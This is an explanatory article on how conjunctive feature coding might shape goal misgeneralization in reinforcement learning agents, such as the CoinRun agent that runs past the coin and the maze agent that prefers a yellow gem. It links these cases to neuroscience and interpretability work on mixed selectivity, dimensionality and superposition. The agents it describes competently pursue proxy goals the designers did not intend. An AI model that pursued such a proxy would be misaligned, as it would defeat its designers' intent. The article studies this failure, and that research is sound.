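# How conjunctive feature coding shapes which goals a learned policy generalizes to

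## Goals, incidental features and combinations never seen in training

In conjunctive feature coding, a brain or artificial neural network represents a combination of features, such as a shape and a colour, through activity that is more than the sum of what each feature contributes alone. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. It matters for artificial agents because they often learn a task from objects whose features always occur together, and later encounter those features separately. An agent that has only found reward at a yellow line might later seek yellow things, lines, or only yellow lines. Which it seeks may depend on how its network encodes yellow, line and their combination.

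### Policies, rewards and readouts

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. An agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. The training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The result is a policy, the learned mapping from what the agent observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards in an attempt, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

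The maze-solving agents from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) are a good example. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes one group of them, whose policy network has 3.5 million parameters. The network takes a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze (12,288 numbers) and chooses among five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing).

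A policy network turns a picture into an action through layers of simple units. Each unit responds to the picture with one number, its activity. The list of activities in a layer, *h*₁, *h*₂, … *h*ₙ, is the network's representation of the picture, or its code. A readout is a weighted sum of this list, *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ, that produces a value, a choice or an answer to some question about the picture. The last step of a policy network is typically a set of readouts, one for each action, and a larger sum makes its action more likely. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also have a "critic", a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Researchers can also fit their own readouts, called probes, to the same list, for instance to test whether an object's colour can be recovered from it.

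Neuroscientists use the same idea when they ask what information one brain area can get from another. The review *Neural population coding* describes downstream areas as extracting information through linear combinations of neural activity. This is an assumption about brains, and *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* points out that the brain has mechanisms that could also support nonlinear decoding. The final step of an artificial network is usually linear by design. In either case, a weighted sum can only use what the list already contains.

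### The yellow line and the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes from Procgen, a suite of simple video games with computer-generated levels. The reward lay at a yellow diagonal line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the maze's layout, its size (from 3×3 to 25×25), the position of the goal and the background texture all varied at random during training, so the agent had to recognize the line rather than memorize a route. The experimenters then replaced the yellow line with two new objects at random places, a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102).

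Langosco and colleagues excluded trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem, which is reasonable, since touching the line on the way shows no preference for it. They mention no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem lay on the way to the line, and including those would raise the 89% figure, though probably not by much. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner. These effects alone are unlikely to have turned an even split into 89%.

 

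The 102 are trials of one trained agent, so the number measures how consistently that agent preferred the gem. It doesn't measure how often training would produce such an agent, a question that *Colour versus Shape* later reopened.

Yellow and line are both features of the object the agent learned to reach. A feature is goal-relevant if it defines the goal the designer intends, and incidental if it accompanied that goal in training but isn't part of it. These labels depend only on the designer's intention. If the designer wanted lines, yellow was incidental and the agent chose the wrong object. If the designer wanted yellow things, the agent chose correctly. If the designer wanted only yellow lines, neither of the available objects met the goal.

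In CoinRun, another Procgen game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the coin from its usual place by moving it to random locations, and the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still missed the coin somewhat less often than would be expected of a policy that could not see the coin and touched it only by accident, so it did not ignore the coin altogether.

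Both experiments are now old, and they used networks that were tiny by current standards to play simple games. The coin agent is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it. Such simple games are appealing because an experimenter can list nearly every feature that correlated with the reward.

### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one the designer meant the training reward to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies a goal that is a poor proxy for what they want. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for collecting coins, so the goal was not misspecified, but the agent still learned to run to the right.

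Under this definition, a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts competently. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it can learn by following an expert partner. When the agent's view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of capability and not goal misgeneralization. When the expert is replaced with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the failure is goal misgeneralization, because the agent skilfully follows this partner around every obstacle while its score falls, even though it can observe the score.

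Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation that compares two explanations of an agent's path. In the first, the agent is trying to maximize some reward function, and each candidate reward function has a prior weight. In the second, the agent is a "device" that reacts to observations by a fixed rule and has no aim. If the first explanation makes the path more probable and the reward on the new task is low, the policy has misgeneralized its goal. In a 20×20 grid world, the calculation gave paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. It gave a probability of about 0.07 to paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorized route. The researchers built these paths by rule to imitate the two failures, so the exercise checks the definition but provides no new evidence about trained networks. They also concede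 that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do so. They infer the goal from the model's behaviour. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does well at the corresponding task, even if nothing inside the model represents that goal.

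### Pulling the features apart

The choice between the gem and the red line is a cue-conflict test, which separates features that always occurred together in training to see which one the agent follows. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) describes the best-known example in machine learning, a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard network labelled it an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence, and its top three answers included no kind of cat.

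Researchers usually summarise the results of many such pictures by dividing the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this ratio hides how strongly a network uses either cue. A network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time scores the same as one that manages 80% and 20%. Similarly, in the maze, an 89% preference for the gem could reflect a strong pull towards yellow, or a weak pull towards yellow and almost none towards lines. One remedy is to also record how often an agent reaches neither object. Brown and Young (2026) do this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using newer mazes where shape tends to influence choices more than colour does.

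Cue-conflict tests are also limited because they can distinguish two goals only if they separate the features those goals depend on. In CoinRun, the agent's running past the coin fits both "move right" and "go to the wall", because the wall stood at the right-hand end of every level. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it every time it got there (n=114), which favours "move right". However, the critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just short of the wall, so the policy and critic had learned to rely on different features even though they shared layers.

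### Why the training reward cannot decide

The table compares three policies for the yellow-line maze. One heads for anything yellow, one for any line, and one only for yellow lines. A 1 means the policy would seek the object, and a 0 means it would not.

| Object | Seek yellow | Seek lines | Seek yellow lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow gem (test) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
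| Red line (test) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every training maze belongs to the top row. All three policies take the same path in these mazes and collect the same reward, so the reward does not favor any one of them. More training on such mazes does not change this.

Suppose the agent's behaviour reflects a value for each object, which is the sum of *a* if the object is yellow, *b* if it is a line, and a further *c* if it is both. Training constrains only the total for a yellow line, *a* + *b* + *c*, so it doesn't determine the three amounts separately. At the test, the yellow gem is worth *a* and the red line is worth *b*, so a steady preference for the gem suggests that *a* is larger than *b*. The test doesn't measure *c*, because neither object has both features. An agent with a large *c* and a small *a* could therefore look as if it valued only yellow.

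In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the true goal. Such levels provide no signal against pursuing the proxy. Every yellow-line maze is non-distinguishing, whether we take colour or shape to be the true goal.

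Adding a few levels that distinguish the goals may not be enough. If these levels make up 1% of training and the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore stop at that policy. This shows only what can happen, and results may be better in practice. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved generalization.

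*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related proof for two goals that share all their optimal policies in training but diverge sharply elsewhere. An agent that can pursue the unintended goal everywhere is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training. A training procedure that guarantees only optimal behaviour in training may therefore produce this agent. Again, the proof shows that such an agent exists, but not how likely training is to find it.

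When several policies fit the training data equally well, the problem is underspecified, and something other than the reward must determine which policy the network learns. Shah and colleagues name two candidates, random effects (such as the initial values of the network's parameters) and inductive biases (the tendencies of an architecture and training algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others). Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features, or features that the network's biases favour. This is plausible, but it does not let us predict which features those are.

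### From a code to a goal

The answer may lie partly in how the network encodes features, and the argument that conjunctive coding contributes has three steps.

First, training has to leave the network with a code that mixes features measurably. In an additive code, the activity that a yellow line evokes is a fixed contribution from yellow plus another from line, while a conjunctive code also includes a component that appears only when the two occur together. A researcher can examine this in the lists of activities without watching the agent do anything.

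The mix then has to constrain what the agent does with combinations it has never met. Training fits the readout weights to the activity that yellow lines evoke. A yellow gem evokes activity that overlaps with this to some degree, and the same weights apply to the overlap. If the form of the code determines how much of the learned value carries over to the gem and how much to the red line, then measuring the code should help predict which one the agent chooses.

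Finally, the behaviour has to count as pursuing a goal, and researchers disagree about when it does. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent performs well at some task that one can name. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds difficulties both in inferring goals from behaviour and in probing for them inside a model, and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses both methods. It compares a language-model agent's routes through a grid world with the best possible ones, and uses probes to test whether information about the goal can be recovered from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasons.

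## Pure, additive and conjunctive coding

Four objects are enough to work out how a single unit codes colour and shape: a red cross, a red circle, a blue cross and a blue circle. Let *c*, which from here on stands for colour, be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Let *s* be +1 for a cross and −1 for a circle. The unit's activity *r* is then

*r* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*c* + *b*₂*s* + *b*₃*cs*

The formula has four coefficients and each unit has four responses, so the formula fits any unit exactly. *b*₀ is the unit's average activity, while *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how much the activity changes with colour and shape, respectively. The product *cs* is +1 for the red cross and the blue circle and −1 for the other two objects, so *b*₃ measures how much the effect of colour depends on shape.

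A unit has pure selectivity if only *b*₁ or only *b*₂ is nonzero. It mixes the features linearly if *b*₁ and *b*₂ are both nonzero and *b*₃ is zero. Its coding is conjunctive if *b*₃ is nonzero, whatever the other coefficients are. A code is additive if *b*₃ is zero in every unit, so it can contain pure units, linearly mixing units or both.

Suppose a unit's activity is 1 for the red cross and 0 for the other three objects. Each coefficient is the average, over the four objects, of the response times the matching sign. Only the red cross contributes, and its signs are all +1, so all four coefficients are 1/4. If the four objects are equally common, the variance of the unit's activity is *b*₁² + *b*₂² + *b*₃², and each term is 1/16. Two thirds of the variance is therefore additive, even though the unit responds to only one combination.

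A conjunctive unit can still carry information about single features. The red-cross unit is active for half of the red objects and for none of the blue ones, so its activity is evidence about colour. Only a unit with *r* = *cs*, which is equally active for red crosses and blue circles, carries no information about either feature alone.

Conjunctive units are easy to produce. Many artificial networks use rectified units, which add up their inputs and output zero if the sum is negative. A rectified unit with the input *c* + *s* − 1 outputs 1 for the red cross and 0 for the other three objects, so a single ordinary unit can turn an additive code into a conjunctive one. Random wiring also produces conjunctive units. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in simulated networks with random recurrent connections responded to a combination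 of task variables in a way that the variables' separate effects did not explain. Finding some conjunctive coding in a trained policy would therefore not be surprising, and measuring how much there is would be much more informative than showing that it exists.

Measuring that size requires responses to all four objects. Suppose a researcher records responses only to red crosses and blue circles. Then *c* always equals *s*, *cs* is always 1, and the formula shrinks to *r* = (*b*₀ + *b*₃) + (*b*₁ + *b*₂)*c*. A colour unit and a shape unit now look identical, and the conjunctive part, *b*₃, can't be separated from the average, *b*₀. Weaker correlations between features can also mislead. *INTENSE* (2026) analysed recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, and attributed about 40% of apparent mixed selectivity to correlations among the animals' behaviours.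 The yellow-line agents are an extreme case because their training contains only one of the four combinations, so finding out how they code colour and shape requires showing them objects from outside their training.

### What an additive code cannot express

Suppose an agent should approach an object that is red or a cross, but not one that is both. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and it picks out the red circle and the blue cross. A readout of an additive code with one colour unit and one shape unit has the form *w*₀ + *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*s*, and gives these values:

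| Object | Approach? | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | No | *w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂ |
| Blue circle | No | *w*₀ − *w*₁ − *w*₂ |
| Red circle | Yes | *w*₀ + *w*₁ − *w*₂ |
| Blue cross | Yes | *w*₀ − *w*₁ + *w*₂ |

The first two values add up to 2*w*₀, and so do the last two. For the readout to be above some threshold for both objects to approach and below it for both objects to avoid, the second sum would have to be larger, so no choice of weights works.

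Adding more units of the same kind doesn't help. For any unit, the summed responses to the red cross and the blue circle minus the summed responses to the other two objects equal 4*b*₃. This difference is zero for every unit in an additive code, so it is also zero for any weighted sum of those units. Adding one conjunctive unit removes this restriction. If *u* is the activity of the red-cross unit, the readout 1 + *c* + *s* − 4*u* equals −*cs*, which is +1 for the two objects to approach and −1 for the two to avoid.

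There are 16 ways to divide four objects into those to approach and those to avoid. An additive code with a threshold can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite. It can pick out red crosses alone, for example, since *c* + *s* is greater than 1 only for a red cross. So an agent that approaches yellow lines and ignores both yellow gems and red lines does not necessarily have a conjunctive code. Graded values can distinguish the two codes, because in an additive code the difference in value between a line and a gem is the same whether both are yellow or both are red. A yellow line therefore cannot have a value of 1 while the other three objects have a value of 0.

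### Dimensionality

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, describe the same restriction geometrically. Each object is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and its position on each axis is that unit's activity. In an additive code that distinguishes both features, the four objects are the corners of a parallelogram. XOR requires separating one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which no straight cut can do. A conjunctive component moves the corners out of a single plane to form a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can then separate any group of corners from the rest.

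The dimensionality of a representation is the smallest number of axes needed to specify the positions of all its points. It is 2 for the parallelogram and 3 for the tetrahedron. Fusi and colleagues formally define it as the rank of a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per condition. The rank is the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. This definition usually counts the points' offset from zero as another dimension, which gives 3 for the parallelogram and 4 for the tetrahedron.

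The gap in dimensionality between additive and conjunctive codes grows quickly as features are added. With *n* features that each take *k* values, an additive code has at most *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 dimensions, counting the offset, while a conjunctive code can have up to *kⁿ*, one for each combination. (Fusi and colleagues give the first bound as *nk* − 1, which is correct only for two features.) Three features with four values each give at most 10 dimensions for an additive code and 64 for a conjunctive one. Linear mixing can't raise the additive limit, because a weighted sum of pure units adds no new dimension. Copies of the same conjunctive unit don't add dimensions either, so high dimensionality also requires units that respond to different combinations.

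High dimensionality is useful because the number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with it. An animal or a network can therefore respond to the same set of objects in many different ways without changing its representation of them.

If the true points lie on a plane, noise will push the recorded points slightly off it, and the rank of the matrix will be higher than the code's true dimensionality. One remedy is to fit readouts for many different classifications, count how many still work on held-out trials, and infer the dimensionality from that count.

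### Evidence from monkeys

That method comes from the best-known experiment on conjunctive coding, which Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) reported in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings of more than 200 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of macaques, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and short-term memory. The monkeys saw two pictures, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In some trials they then had to compare this sequence with a second one, and in others they had to pick out the pictures in the right order with eye movements. Twelve possible sequences and two types of test made 24 conditions.

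Rigotti and colleagues first asked whether the neurons with an easily described preference, such as being more active in one type of test, were the ones that carried the information. They removed each neuron's overall preference for one aspect of the task from the data and could still decode that aspect from the population. In the four-object formula, this is like setting *b*₁ to zero in every unit. The colour is still recoverable, because *c* is the product of *s* and *cs*, although no single weighted sum can give it for all four objects. The result shows that combinations alone can preserve information about a feature, but a simple readout may still need the additive part to decode it.

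They then estimated the dimensionality, which reached the maximum that the conditions allowed but collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Fusi and colleagues point out that the identity of both pictures could still be decoded with high accuracy on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys hadn't missed or forgotten a picture. The difference was in the conjunctive component of the activity. This is the strongest reason to think that the brain uses conjunctive coding and doesn't merely exhibit it, but the evidence is only a correlation, because nobody removed the conjunctive component to see whether mistakes followed.

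A later experiment found much less conjunctive coding. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to compare the positions of two squares shown three seconds apart. They tested whether each neuron's preference for a position depended on whether the square came first or second, which is a test of *b*₃. The preference depended on order in 35 of 404 prefrontal neurons (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). The test had a false-positive rate of 5%, so about 20 prefrontal and 33 parietal neurons would have passed by chance. The results therefore show only a little conjunctive coding in the prefrontal cortex and no evidence of it in the parietal cortex.

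Dang and colleagues also saw no drop in conjunctive coding on error trials. They caution that there may have been too little conjunctive coding for a drop to show, and that they had fewer error trials to analyse. Their caution is warranted, because their measure of the conjunctive effect averaged 0.95 on correct trials in the prefrontal cortex, when noise alone would give about 1. A measure already at the level of noise can't fall much further, so the lack of a drop does little to contradict Rigotti and colleagues. The low measure on correct trials does show that a demanding memory task can be performed without much conjunctive coding of the particular variables an experimenter chooses.

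The two studies also used different measures. Dang and colleagues counted the neurons that individually passed a test, whereas the other study measured dimensionality, which depends on the whole population. Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, note that selectivities too weak to stand out in single neurons can have a strong effect collectively. Whether a neuron counts as pure also depends on which variables are tested. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, warn that a neuron that seems selective for one feature may be a mixed neuron that nobody has tested with enough others. They also point out that "feature" is a vague term. A neuron tuned to a position on a screen counts as pure if position is treated as one feature, but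 as mixed if the horizontal and vertical coordinates are treated as two.

### Reliability under noise

Conjunctive coding may have a second advantage, unrelated to XOR. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, compared how well different codes withstand noise when each uses the same energy, defined as the sum of the squared activities.

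A pure code for coloured shapes might have four units, one each for red, blue, cross and circle. A red cross activates two of them, so its energy is 2. Changing the cross from red to blue switches one unit off and another on, so the squared distance between the two activity patterns is 2. A conjunctive code has one unit per object. A red cross then activates a single unit, so its energy is 1, but its squared distance from the blue cross is still 2. For the same energy, the conjunctive code therefore places objects that differ in one feature twice as far apart in squared distance, and more noise is needed to confuse them.

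In general, an object has *K* features and each unit responds to a particular combination of *O* of them. Johnston and colleagues call *O* the order of the code. The smallest squared distance between the responses to two objects, divided by the energy, is 2*O*/*K*, so it grows in proportion to the order. At a fixed and fairly low noise level, pure codes produced several orders of magnitude more decoding errors than the best conjunctive code.

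Conjunctive codes need more units than pure codes. A complete code of order *O* for features with *n* values each needs *n*ᴼ units for every choice of *O* features. For three features with five values each, a pure code needs 15 units and a fully conjunctive one needs 125. Pure codes can perform better if maintaining the extra neurons takes too much of a small energy budget. They can also perform better when the size of an error matters more than its frequency, because a fully conjunctive code is as likely to confuse a red cross with something entirely different as with a blue cross. Highly conjunctive codes also suffer more from some kinds of noise in the input, as opposed to noise in the neurons.

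This argument gives a good reason why brains might mix features that no task requires them to combine, but it applies less well to artificial policies. Their units typically produce the same activity each time they receive the same picture, and training rarely penalises them for being active. If a policy network is highly conjunctive, resistance to neural noise is probably not the reason.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

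Researchers who study the internals of artificial networks use two terms that are easy to confuse with the ones above, but neither implies conjunctive coding. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several features. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

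Two units with activities *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* both respond to colour and to shape, so both are polysemantic. However, half their sum is *c* and half their difference is *s*, so the code is only a rotated and rescaled version of one with a colour unit and a shape unit. It has two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition, and *b*₃ is zero in both units. Polysemantic units can therefore arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found them in trained networks with fewer features than neurons, and suggests they arise because there are many more ways to encode a computation with overlapping sets of neurons than with separate ones.

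A rotation cannot turn an additive code into a conjunctive one, because any weighted sum of units with *b*₃ = 0 also has *b*₃ = 0. A rotation can move the conjunctive component from some units to others, but the sum of *b*₃² over all units stays the same. Measuring conjunctive coding across a population is therefore safer than counting conjunctive units.

Superposition can also occur in a purely additive code. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), that share a single unit with the activity *f*₁ − *f*₂. Positive activity means that the first feature is present, and negative activity means that the second is. If both features are rare, a decoder that uses this rule recovers them almost perfectly, whereas the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each. The code fails when both features are present, because the activity is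 then 0, just as it is when both are absent. The unit therefore does not represent the combination of the two features.

Conversely, conjunctive coding does not need superposition. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) discusses a code with a separate unit for each colour-shape pair. He treats the pairs as the features, so each unit has one meaning, while a neuroscientist would say the same units have nonlinear mixed selectivity. The table applies the terms to these examples, counting colours and shapes as the features.

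| Code | Units respond to several features | More features than dimensions | Conjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and *s* in separate units | No | No | No |
| *c* + *s* and *c* − *s* | Yes | No | No |
| *f*₁ − *f*₂ in one unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| One unit per colour–shape pair | Yes | No | Yes |

A code can have all of these properties at once. Olah describes a dense code in which four on-off units represent 16 coloured shapes, each with an arbitrary pattern. Shi and colleagues review experiments on trained language models, which found single neurons in early layers that distinguish a compound word from other word pairs sharing one of its parts, but also respond to unrelated phrases. These neurons are both sensitive to a combination and polysemantic.

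Olah points out that in the code with one unit per pair, a probe can detect perfectly whether an object is red by adding up the activities of all the red units, yet he thinks it would be wrong to say that the code has a "red" feature. A colour probe's success therefore doesn't show whether a code is conjunctive or additive. A probe for XOR can distinguish the two, and researchers have tried such probes on language models.

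### Binding

Binding is the problem of representing which features belong to the same object when there are several objects. It differs from the XOR problem, which arises even with one object at a time. The maze test from Langosco and colleagues raises the binding problem because the agent sees a yellow gem and a red line in the same picture. If a network has units for yellow, red, gem and line, and sums each unit's activity over the whole picture, all four are active, exactly as they would be for a yellow line and a red gem. The agent could not tell whether the object it was trained to reach was there.

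A code with one unit per pair solves the problem, since the two scenes activate different units. Olah lists this ability to represent any set of objects among the code's advantages. Location can also link features. The maze agents' network initially processes each small patch of the picture separately, so it can link yellow and gem when they occur in the same place. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses networks that may attach the same identifying label to all of an object's features. The label refers to the object without describing it, so a researcher looking for units that mean "yellow" or "line" could miss it.

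Rentzeperis and colleagues review feature integration theory, the classic proposal that attention binds features in human vision. According to this theory, the visual system registers colours and orientations separately and combines them only for the object a person is attending to. This would explain why a red target among green objects seems to pop out, while a red horizontal bar among green horizontal and red vertical ones takes longer to find as the number of bars grows. But people can find some combinations just as quickly as single features, and many neurons in the earliest visual areas of the cortex are selective for both colour and orientation. In one experiment they describe, people had to match alternating colours with alternating orientations. People could do this only at fewer than three presentations per second when the colours and orientations were in different places, but at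 more than six times that rate when the two were superimposed. This suggests that the brain codes the colour and orientation of one object jointly at an early stage, and needs a slower process to relate features across space.

### Two kinds of mixture

The same value of *b*₃ can have opposite implications for an agent's goal, depending on what the designer intends. A unit for yellow lines represents the intended goal if colour and shape jointly define it, but if the designer wants lines of any colour, the same unit ties the agent's goal to colour, which is incidental.

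Most of the neuroscience concerns the first kind of mixture. In the task that Rigotti and colleagues used, the correct response depended on both pictures and the type of test, so the monkeys needed combinations of them. Fusi and colleagues argue that the brain should discard irrelevant factors and then expand the remaining ones into a high-dimensional code. When a task depends on a single variable, they say, the best representation encodes just that variable. For example, a listener who has to say which of two sounds is louder needs only the difference in loudness, and a readout fitted to a few examples works better if the code has already been reduced to that difference.

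Real neurons are less selective than this. Johnston and colleagues reanalysed recordings from monkeys that categorised moving dots by direction and, on some trials, had to make an eye movement that was irrelevant to the category. Of 61 neurons in a parietal area, 31 responded to particular combinations of category and eye movement, even though no decision depended on the combination. This is the closest these experiments come to mixing a goal-relevant feature with an incidental one. The match is imperfect because the monkeys had to make the eye movement when the task required it, and the experimenters varied it independently of the category.

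Training on yellow lines offers no such variation, so the advice of Fusi and colleagues is impossible to follow, because a network can discard an irrelevant factor only if its training shows that the factor is irrelevant. Constant pairing may even favour a conjunctive code. Johnston and colleagues note that if some combinations of features are more common than others, a conjunctive code can represent the common ones with more of its activity, which a pure code cannot do without interactions between its units. They leave open whether this would improve performance overall. If a policy did learn such a code, it would represent the goal most precisely for the one pairing it had always seen, and might generalise less well to lines of other colours as a result.

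## How learning changes the mix of codes

A useful code has to support both discrimination and generalization, which tend to conflict. Discrimination means that a readout can separate conditions in whatever way a task requires, and generalization means that it can apply what it has learned about some conditions to others. Conjunctive coding helps with discrimination because it lets a readout pick out any group of objects. It can hinder generalization because, if a cross evokes very different activity in red than in blue, little of what a readout learns about red crosses applies to blue ones. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi wrote about this trade-off in 2013.

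*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes a range of codes. At one end, each condition evokes a random pattern of activity. A linear readout can then separate the conditions in any way, but nothing it learns about one condition carries over to another. At the other end, the code has a single dimension and keeps only the information needed for the current task. It generalizes well but is of little use for any other task. Codes with a separate direction for each feature lie in between. Training can move a network along this range, so a policy's code may change as it learns.

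### Two measures

Four objects can be split into two equal groups in three ways: by colour, by shape, and by XOR (red crosses and blue circles against the other two). In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) use every such split to measure discrimination. For each split, they fit a linear decoder to some trials from every condition and test it on other trials from the same conditions. The shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy over all the splits, not a count of dimensions. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 1 means a linear decoder can learn every split.

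Their measure of generalization, cross-condition generalization performance, tests a decoder on whole conditions that were left out of its training, not just on left-out trials. For shape, a researcher trains a decoder to tell red crosses from red circles, tests it on blue crosses and blue circles, repeats this with the colours swapped, and averages the two accuracies. The representation of shape is abstract if this average is higher than it would be if each condition evoked a random pattern.

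The selectivity coefficients *b*₂ (for shape) and *b*₃ (for the combination) show what this test depends on. Changing a circle into a cross changes a unit's activity by 2(*b*₂ + *b*₃) if the object is red, and by 2(*b*₂ − *b*₃) if it is blue. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, compare the two lists of changes across all units by the cosine of the angle between them, which they call the abstraction score, *α*. If the shape and combination components point in perpendicular directions, then

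*α* = (1 − *ν*)/(1 + *ν*),

where *ν* is the sum of *b*₃² over all units divided by the sum of *b*₂². The table gives the score for three codes.

| Code | *ν* | *α* | Shape decoder fitted on red, tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour unit and one shape unit | 0 | 1 | Works equally well |
| One unit per object | 1 | 0 | At chance |
| Units that respond only to XOR | Infinite | −1 | Systematically wrong |

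A modest conjunctive component can noticeably increase decoding errors. Suppose that noise is Gaussian and that a perfectly aligned decoder would misclassify 2% of blue objects. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, a *ν* of 1/3 lowers *α* to 0.5 and raises the error to 15%.

That formula assumes that the decoder's threshold is reset to the midpoint between the blue objects. A decoder that keeps its old threshold can fail even with an additive code. Suppose the only unit's activity is *c* + *s*, which is 2 for a red cross and 0 for a red circle. The decoder sets its threshold at 1, but a blue cross gives an activity of 0, so the decoder classifies it as a circle. An additive code is therefore abstract only if colour does not shift activity along the direction that the shape decoder uses.

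*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports that during high-frequency stimulation, the dimensionality of cortical activity before a movement rose and cross-condition generalization fell, as expected from the trade-off between them.

### High scores on both measures

The trade-off is not strict. A linear decoder can learn XOR if the conjunctive component is large compared with the noise, and a shape decoder generalizes well if that component is small compared with the shape component. With little noise, a code can meet both conditions. For example, if *ν* is 0.1, *α* is still 0.82.

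Bernardi and colleagues found such codes in two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, without warning, the correct response to every picture reversed. The monkeys had learned that the responses all reversed at once. After seeing one or more pictures under the new rules, they responded correctly more often than chance to pictures they had not yet seen since the switch. The four pictures and two sets of rules, or contexts, made eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

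The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas. Just before a picture appeared, the shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in each area. All three areas nevertheless represented both context and whether the previous trial had been rewarded in an abstract format. The researchers also simulated additive codes that generalized as well as the recorded activity. The recorded activity had a higher shattering dimensionality than any of these simulations, so the recorded codes must have had a conjunctive component.

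The mix of codes shifted within a trial. After the picture appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to almost 0.9. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context about 90% of the time, but cross-condition generalization for context fell to chance. The monkey has to combine the context with the picture at roughly this time to choose a response, so more conjunctive coding would make sense. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this explanation but had too few neurons to test it.

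They also report that cross-condition generalization for context was significantly lower when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary decoding was not. However, the average drops were similar, at 0.07 to 0.11 for generalization and 0.05 to 0.07 for ordinary decoding, and the estimates for ordinary decoding were much noisier. The data therefore don't show that generalization suffered more, or that mistakes come from losing the abstract format rather than the information itself.

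Bernardi and colleagues found the same kind of code in an artificial network trained on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Of the 35 ways to split the eight digits into two equal groups, only these two were abstract in the last hidden layer, yet the shattering dimensionality was 0.96. They also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of training runs, context became abstract in the last layer, although it was not explicitly represented in the inputs or outputs.

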